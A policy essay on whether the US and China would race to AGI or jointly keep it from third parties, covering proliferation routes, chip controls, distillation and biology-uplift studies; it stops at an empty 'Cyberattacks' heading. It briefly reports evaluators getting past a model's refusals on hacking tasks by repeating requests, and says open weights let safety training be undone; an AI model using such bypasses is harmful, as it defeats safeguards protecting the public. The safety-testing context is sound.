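# Would the United States and China Race to AGI or Work Together to Keep It from Others?

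## The question, the actors and the terms

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and the strongest systems from both countries may be approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Developers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere are months or years behind. If AGI arrives while the United States and China still lead, their governments will face a choice. Each could try to get its own companies to AGI first and stop the other from following, or the two could work together to keep AGI from everyone else, including other governments, criminal groups and anyone with enough computers to run a stolen copy. They could also do some of both, and American officials already talk as though the two countries will.

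### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which is close to the definition above. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a looser one, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Someone could argue that AGI already exists under the loosest definition, while under the strictest a system that designs chips better than any engineer would not qualify if it failed at some ordinary piece of human reasoning. CNAS adds that AGI may not arrive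 at one observable moment. In that case, Washington and Beijing could each be unsure whether the other had it, which would complicate any agreement that depended on the term.

A *holder* is a state, company or group that controls an AGI and can run it without anyone else's permission. A customer who pays for access isn't a holder, because the supplier can cut the customer off. A developer whose system depends on other companies' models isn't one either. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the Japanese company Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra can match one of the best American models by using US labs' work as interchangeable infrastructure. If all those labs withdrew access, Sakana would lose most of that capability.

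*Proliferation* is an increase in the number of holders of AGI. It can happen when another country develops AGI independently, when a thief or an insider copies a model, or when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). An AGI released this way could have hundreds of holders within days.

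A *non-state actor* is a company, criminal group, terrorist group or individual acting without a government's authority. The term covers Moonshot and the American developer Anthropic as well as ransomware gangs, though people tend to use it for villains. Keeping AGI from non-state actors is therefore an odder aim than it sounds, because companies in this category are building it.

In a *race*, each side develops faster than it would choose to if the other were not competing, usually sacrificing some safety. A lab that cuts two months of planned testing to two weeks because a foreign rival is about to launch is racing, but one that hurries because its customers are impatient is not. By this definition, it is less clear than headlines imply that the United States and China are racing to AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's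 AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, likewise describes China as more concerned with practical applications and with spreading them through its economy. Still, one side can speed up because it fears a rival that is focused on something else, and this can then alarm the rival.

The last two terms describe very different kinds of cooperation. *Joint restriction* means that the United States and China act together to keep AGI from everyone else, whether or not they also limit themselves. For example, both might require their labs to guard model weights against theft and refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to third countries. *Mutual restraint* means that the two agree to limit their own development, say by promising not to train a more powerful model until inspectors have tested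 the last one.

Mutual restraint is probably the harder of the two to get, because each power has to give up some of its own progress and trust the other to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, discuss a proposal along those lines from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They think it is too ambitious for the present talks. In the best-known joint statement so far, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say even this was not a bargain, because each leader thought the policy wise for his own reasons and would have kept to it regardless.

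### Two questions and four combinations

Whether the United States and China race or cooperate is a separate question from how widely AGI spreads. In either case, AGI could spread widely or remain limited to a few actors. Arguments about the two countries often treat these questions as one, as if cooperation would automatically mean fewer AGIs in the world.

| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
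| **Race** | The United States and China each build AGI as fast as they can, guard it closely and deny chips to each other. The cost keeps everyone else out. | In the rush, thieves copy one model and a lab publishes another to win users abroad. Dozens of states and groups soon run their own AGI. |
| **Cooperation** | The two powers agree to lock down model weights and to withhold advanced chips from third countries. | The two powers help to fund shared development and publish the results, so that governments, universities and companies in many countries run AGI independently. |

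The bottom right-hand cell gets the least attention, though it has had advocates of a sort. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketches a "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", in which many governments fund a common body that pools data and computing power and tests whether AI systems are trustworthy. In July 2026, Xi Jinping used a conference in Shanghai to set out a vision of open, globally shared AI, according to CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*. China would lead Xi's version, so Washington would presumably reject it.

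A state can race its rival and restrict third parties at the same time, and the US government has more or less announced that it intends to do both. During the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that remark alongside Bessent's plan for a US-Chinese protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state bad actors. Semafor reported that he called the two countries the "AI superpowers" while insisting that America was the undisputed leader.

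This is coherent because a terrorist group with AGI would threaten both countries, whichever was ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Once its model of the race includes risks such as misuse and proliferation, conditions can arise in which the racers cooperate on nonproliferation.

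In practice the two aims conflict. Publishing a model's weights helps win users abroad, but it also makes the model available to criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open, because China wants them embedded in technology infrastructure at home and overseas. Washington has similar ambitions and praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A meaningful joint restriction would therefore set both governments back in their competition with each other, China more than the United States.

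The two powers could also move from one cell to another over time. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Joint restriction seems most natural in the last phase, when both governments have AGI to protect, though a third party may already have a copy by then.

### What concentration does to the balance of power

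A study by Pavel and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published in July 2025, gives reasons to doubt that the country now in front would gain the most if only a few parties held AGI. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and ended with eight. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is, from a single actor or small coalition to many actors, and in the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts development. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood, so the set can help readers see what could happen but not judge how probable it is.

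"The New '90s" is the centralised scenario that favours the United States. AI turns out to be better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development to keep AI from spreading, working closely with American companies. Everyone else reaches AGI more than a year later and takes years longer to put it to use. The United States then decides who gets access, much as it set the terms of world politics after the Soviet collapse.

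"Authoritarian Advantage" is just as centralised and favours China. In this scenario, AGI suits governments that can watch their populations closely and push through rapid change, while privacy law and public consultation slow its adoption in democracies. China gains its strength by using AI across its society and by exporting surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and it does not need to invent AGI first. CNAS similarly argues that AGI would not by itself make either country dominant. A state has to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this will sometimes fail.

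In "Cold War 2", the two countries develop roughly equal AGI even though each tries to deny the other resources. Pavel and colleagues class the outcome as good for American adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Neither side feels able to slow down, and the rivalry leaves little room to coordinate on safety. They count the scenario as decentralised development because more than one actor succeeds, but AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and the two leaders crowd out the rest. It therefore belongs under race and few holders in the table above. They describe real proliferation in a different scenario, "The Wild Frontier", in which chips are plentiful, weights leak or go public, and states struggle against groups that AGI has suddenly made powerful.

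"The Corked Bottle" comes closest to cooperation. A large AI malfunction, such as one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring. Washington and Beijing both sign, but both then skirt the rules because inspections are patchy and each suspects the other of doing the same. The treaty still slows development and keeps AGI from non-state actors. It is more plausible that joint restriction holds while mutual restraint fails than that the treaty works perfectly or collapses at once.

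Pavel and colleagues mention that AGI might strengthen the United States and its adversaries together, at the expense of the rest of the world. A successful joint restriction would aim for this outcome, but it is not one of their eight scenarios. They treat it as part of the scenarios where one side wins because, they argue, such gains tend to favour one side. They may be right, and that tendency would also give the weaker partner a reason to distrust the arrangement.

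### Who leads, and why companies count

As of December 2026 American companies lead, Chinese companies are close behind, and everyone else is well back. Raschka found that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind. That gap is far smaller than "The New '90s" assumes. The order can also change. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Kimi came out in October, it scored above the OpenAI and Google models on another of the firm's indices, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power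 in leading AI chips, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. In late 2025 Negele and colleagues put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and in August 2026 CEPA still found no European firm near the top.

Governments did not build any of these leading models, and they do not fully control who gets them. MacCarthy and Schonander's account of Claude Mythos shows how control over access can shift between a company and a government. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic instead shared it with selected organisations, eventually 150 of them in 15 countries, so that they could repair their systems. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. For two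 months, a private company set its own nonproliferation policy. On 12 June the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until the government relented. An American lab that built AGI would therefore remain a holder only as long as the US government allowed it.

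Beijing would also have to deal with many more companies than Washington. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. They include unlikely developers such as Meituan, a food-delivery company, which released a competitive model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. To fulfill a promise to keep AGI from third parties, Washington might need the compliance of three firms, while Beijing would need that of dozens, including some that few people outside China had heard of a year earlier.

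Limiting how many actors hold AGI leaves fewer chances for misuse, meaning that someone deliberately uses AGI to cause harm on a large scale. But it also makes it easier for one person, group or state to seize control of an AGI and take power that nobody else is strong enough to check.

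## How AGI could spread beyond the United States and China

Washington and Beijing can only partly control how many others have AGI. A third country or a private group could pay to use another party's AGI, build its own, or obtain a copy, and the two governments control some of these routes much better than others.

### Paying for access

Most customers use advanced AI through a paid service, sending requests over the internet to a model that the developer keeps in a data centre. A foreign ministry or a fraud gang with a subscription could use nearly all of an AGI's abilities, as much as it could afford. Without the model's weights, however, it could not alter the model or keep using it after the supplier cut off access.

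*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer can do while a model's weights stay private: monitor requests, ban users, tighten safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model. Either government can order its own companies to do these things, as Washington did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Paid access is therefore the easiest route for them to close. It lets customers use an AGI without having its weights, but it can still be dangerous because someone might need an AGI's help only once to do serious damage.

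### Building an AGI

A state that wanted its own AGI would first need chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country that was far behind and then acquires enough chips for a frontier training run. Building a data centre would not delay such a country for long. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, should take 12 months.

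A shortage of chips might keep other countries from building AGI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. The United States can block most sales through export controls, with help from the allies that host these companies. China can withhold the chips it makes, which will matter more as its production grows.

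Renting chips is harder to police, because a renter that trains a model on someone else's machines can download the weights afterward and keep the model without owning a chip. Barnett still prefers renting over selling chips to small buyers, because it keeps the hardware in a few large sites that a government can find. This only helps if someone checks what the renters are training.

Even with the chips, a newcomer would still have much to learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up, which is roughly the position of many Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run, so a lab with less compute learns more slowly as well as training smaller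 models. Epoch AI concludes that such labs probably can't compete at the frontier. But a state that only wants AGI just has to reach a point the leaders have already passed, which it can do without ever catching up. It would still lack the leaders' next model and the compute to run as many copies as they do.

The United States and China can deny a third country chips and perhaps threaten it, but they can't forbid it to try to build AGI, and they can do much less to stop people and ideas from moving. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of what works with them, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to set others working on it. Despite limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning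 model, o1, with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives both examples, and adds that a follower still has to run its own training, which might take three months, while the leaders continue to advance.

People and ideas can spread the method for building AGI, but not a finished model. Governments can prosecute the most serious thefts. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). They can do little about researchers who go home. For years the United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers who came to its institutions, partly because it pays better, but The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89 per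 cent drop in AI talent moving to the United States. If fewer researchers settle there, more will work in places where Washington has no say.

### Stealing a copy or downloading one

Running a stolen AGI would take far less hardware than building one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, which gives a thief several possible targets.

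Anyone who stole an AGI's weights would immediately have the same model as the victim and could remove its safeguards. The thief would not get the staff who built the model or the next version they make. A group with one small cluster could run only a few copies at a time, which might be enough to design a weapon but not to transform an economy. The government where the weights are stored is responsible for preventing theft, since it can impose security rules on the lab. The other government could help mainly by not stealing the weights itself and by punishing its own hackers.

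An open release lets others get the same model without stealing it. AISI notes that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

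Companies have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, spreading it further than Moonshot could alone. Companies also change their minds about whether to release weights. According to Epoch AI, Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once the leading advocate of openness, moved towards closed releases. Whether the first AGI becomes public could depend on which company builds it and how short of chips that company is.

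Only the developer's own government can stop the release of an open-weight model in advance, and nobody can recall the model afterward. The US government has so far chosen not to block such releases, and in the summer it debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models either, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted in August.

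### Distillation and the dispute over it

A customer can also get more lasting value from paid access through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model on them. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

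A lab that distils another lab's model gets a model that no supplier can withdraw, but it is usually weaker than the original. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into four of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the largest of the four scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition test, against 79.8 for R1, and the smallest scored 28.9. Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a lab match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It calls its evidence patchy. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. A lab that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do large-scale training by trial and error.

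American complaints about distillation go back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid service. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and obtained billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory set out which models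 each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it.

The White House had already made the same charge in an April memo. The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander" (PC Gamer) and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar). Chinese regulators were less dismissive in private when US Commerce Department staff raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They did not commit to anything specific.

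The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. Even a severalfold saving doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, so the Chinese labs must also have made substantial improvements of other kinds.

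American labs can detect some distillation and cut off the accounts responsible, or they can restrict their best models to trusted customers. Beijing could order its companies to stop distilling. None of these measures works against someone who distils an open-weight model, because that person runs the original model themselves and nobody else sees the requests.

### How far behind the followers are

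Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Four months is a meaningful lag at the current pace, because the difference in score was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

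Raschka counted the three-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day a closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grew because no better open model had appeared by 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers can't see the questions. US government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and found it weaker in private testing than DeepSeek's report suggested. For hacking, which matters more for misuse than most other abilities, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten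 through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, found a similar lag with a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The lag seems to be four to eight months, though Raschka's figure for Kimi is lower. All of these measurements start from the public release of a closed model. Labs may have had the same ability in private for some time, so the true lag behind the leaders is probably longer. But anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day it appears, so a small country or a criminal group can obtain a model as good as the best one Chinese labs have released openly.

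### How quickly the barrier falls

If no one published or stole an AGI, other parties would have to train their own, which would get easier every year for two reasons. First, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3 times less compute each year to 60 times less. Second, everyone's supply of compute is growing. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is also rising fast. The leading developers keep training more capable models with more compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, about 24 times as many. But this doesn't prevent others from reaching the level the leaders had reached a year earlier.

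Suppose that the first AGI takes as much computation to train as Epoch AI roughly estimates Grok 4 did. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so about 160,000 of them, as many as in a top data centre, could finish the job in three months. If a mid-sized state could gather 16,000 such chips and a small group 16, the state would have a tenth of the chips needed to finish in that time and the group a ten-thousandth.

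The number of years until each party can train the same AGI in three months is log(*G*) / log(*r* × *c*), where *G* is the factor by which its compute falls short (10 or 10,000), *r* is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, and *c* is the factor by which the party's own compute grows each year. If the requirement falls threefold and the state's compute doubles each year, its shortfall shrinks sixfold a year, so closing a tenfold shortfall takes log(10) / log(6), or about 1.3 years.

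| | Requirement falls 3× a year, own compute fixed | Requirement falls 3× a year, own compute doubles | Requirement falls 60× a year, own compute fixed | Requirement falls 60× a year, own compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-sized state** | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| **Small group** | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |

The training itself adds three months. These numbers are illustrative, and the first AGI could easily need far more compute than Grok 4 did, but the result depends on the ratio between the parties' compute, not the absolute amount. Each further tenfold increase in the shortfall adds another six months to two years.

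Some evidence supports the faster columns. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index using an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 using about one-eleventh as many. However, the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot is also one of the companies that Washington accuses of distillation, so a state that the leaders had cut off from their models might not do as well.

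The small group's times are probably too short, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. The formula also assumes that a group with 16 chips knows everything the big labs have learned, and it leaves out the experiments. A more realistic path for such a group is to run a model that someone else trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A group that would need at least two years to train an AGI could run one within months of the first open release.

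### What chip controls have achieved so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026 it announced that it would tighten the limits again. These restrictions are the only large test of whether withholding chips keeps a determined country from advanced AI, and the result is mixed.

Chinese companies remain short of compute, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has suggested that China's lag in AI may be growing. Yet that lag has averaged seven months, which is small for a tenfold difference in compute. It is also unclear how much of the compute gap export controls caused. The Stanford AI Index counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and companies with that much less money would have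 bought fewer chips under any rules. It is hard to say how close China would be without the controls, and I would distrust any precise estimate.

Export controls on chips also push Chinese labs to use chips more efficiently, to distil American models and, in Moonshot's case, perhaps to publish weights so that others will run the models on their own computers. The controls were meant to hold back China, but they may have helped spread capable models to everyone else. They might matter more once AGI exists, because a country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, including copies that do AI research.

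Most third countries are easier to restrict than China because they have no chip industry of their own. But as Chinese suppliers grow, these countries could buy from them, and American controls would then work only if China cooperated.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *The Closing Window* examines what would prevent governments from halting dangerous AI development if they later decided they had to. It covers a hypothetical regime that caps the compute anyone may use for training and gathers large clusters of chips into data centres that inspectors monitor. It identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option to halt development, in four groups: they lose track of the hardware, the cap stops working, someone trains a dangerous model, or political obstacles prevent a halt.

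Barnett grades each by how easily governments could reverse it. Four are reversible, such as lobbying by AI companies and refusal to accept foreign inspectors. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to unrecorded locations. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a dangerous model.

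Merely developing a dangerous model belongs on that list because a state can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. From then on, governments would have to watch the chips that could *run* the model as well as those that could train one. The few chips needed to run a model are much harder to find than the 100,000 needed to train it. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model covers systems that could substantially speed up AI research or that someone could modify into something catastrophic, so AGI would almost certainly qualify.

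These problems make each other worse. As algorithms improve, smaller amounts of compute become worth monitoring, and each untracked chip becomes more useful. Methods for spreading one training run across many small clusters also make it easier to stay below any limit. Because no one knows where the point of no return is, Barnett recommends that governments act early by tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip manufacturing in few hands and requiring labs to report what their models can do.

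The argument is most convincing about copying, and its weakest part is timing. Barnett's grades are judgements without probabilities, and the 3-to-60-fold range for algorithmic progress is so wide that the deadline could fall almost anywhere. Epoch AI's point about experiments also suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, in which case limits on chips would slow both trends. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop everyone, including themselves. A joint restriction that left the United States and China with their own AGIs would require less, but it would still fail if the weights leaked.

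### What restriction could delay

Withholding chips gives the most predictable delay. In the worked example, cutting the mid-sized state from 16,000 chips to 1,600 would delay it by six months to two years. If distillation saves a follower two-thirds of the compute, blocking it would add a shorter delay, about three months at the fast rate of algorithmic progress and a year at the slow one.

Ending open releases would most affect small groups, which can't train an AGI themselves. If China alone stopped its companies from publishing their weights, everyone else would fall back on Ergo, and by Raschka's figures the lag would grow from about three months to about six. If the United States also stopped its companies, the rest of the world would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to catch up and publish. That developer might be European, and neither government could simply order it to keep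 its weights private.

Restrictions can't stop ideas from spreading, and the AlphaFold and o1 cases suggest that a capable team needs only months to work out a method it knows is possible. Better security makes theft less likely in any given year, but it could still happen at any time. With chip limits, closed weights and good security in both countries, a well-organised mid-sized state might get AGI one to three years after the leaders, and a small group might need two years to most of a decade. A single theft or open release could cut both periods to weeks.

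## What other states and non-state groups could do with AGI

The safety case for keeping AGI from everyone else depends on what the newcomers would do with it. It has four premises:

1. AGI would let people without expert training do great harm that now takes experts.
2. Some holders would want to do that harm.
3. The threat of retaliation or punishment would not stop all of them.
4. Defences would not improve fast enough to compensate.

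If all four hold, a catastrophe becomes more likely as AGI spreads. The case for restriction is much weaker if any one of them is false. They may also hold for one kind of attack but not another, so biological weapons and hacking need to be considered separately.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly every ball so far has been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because building one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. If one person in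 a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, no government can reliably prevent a crime that almost everyone abhors, states often fail to solve problems that require them all to act together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they died as a result. Bostrom proposes far more effective policing and global governance, but admits that these could bring dangers of their own, including tyranny.

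In another version of the hypothesis, the danger comes from ordinary governments instead of fanatics. A new technology could give them strong reasons to attack first, for example if two governments could each destroy the other's forces in a surprise strike and each feared that the other was about to launch one.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. AGI isn't obviously one itself, but its holders could discover new technologies much faster. Some of these would be protective and others destructive, and a dangerous discovery does less damage if a defence already exists. Whether AGI makes the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense therefore depends on what it adds to particular weapons.

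### Biological weapons

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much AI improves a person's performance. They usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. For biology novices working at a computer, the uplift is already large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

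The multiple makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, notes that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the AI.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes a similar result for planning. Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent in the group with AI.

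Trials in real laboratories have found that AI helps much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them the best AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

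So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the study's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly at one planning step, and only 12 of them went on to succeed. But only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, which makes the success rate 41 per cent rather than 21. Some readers had taken the original result as proof that novices mainly lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how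 that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, but this may have been a smaller obstacle than it seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that some kinds of tacit knowledge take much longer to learn than others. A novice can pick up basic manual techniques in weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. This is the informed opinion of people with long laboratory experience, not a trial result.

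AGI would presumably remove most of the planning errors, since by definition it does cognitive work as well as skilled people. Novices would still have to do the physical work, get the materials and keep the project secret. Most could still fail, because a real project has many steps and a failure at any one can end it. If novices with a good plan had a 41 per cent chance at each of three independent steps, only 7 per cent would complete all three. But a patient group could practise for longer than eight weeks, or recruit someone who already had the skills.

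That recruit might be more dangerous than any number of novices, because a trained biologist already has lab skills and a reason to order supplies, and AI could fill the gaps in their knowledge. None of the trials above measured how much AI helps experts, so even if all of them had found no uplift for novices, the danger could still be serious. However, there are far fewer experts than novices, and most of them have careers to lose.

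Even large uplift might not raise the danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. Their answer makes sense if attackers also need motive, materials and luck, which AI does less to supply.

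### Cyberattacks

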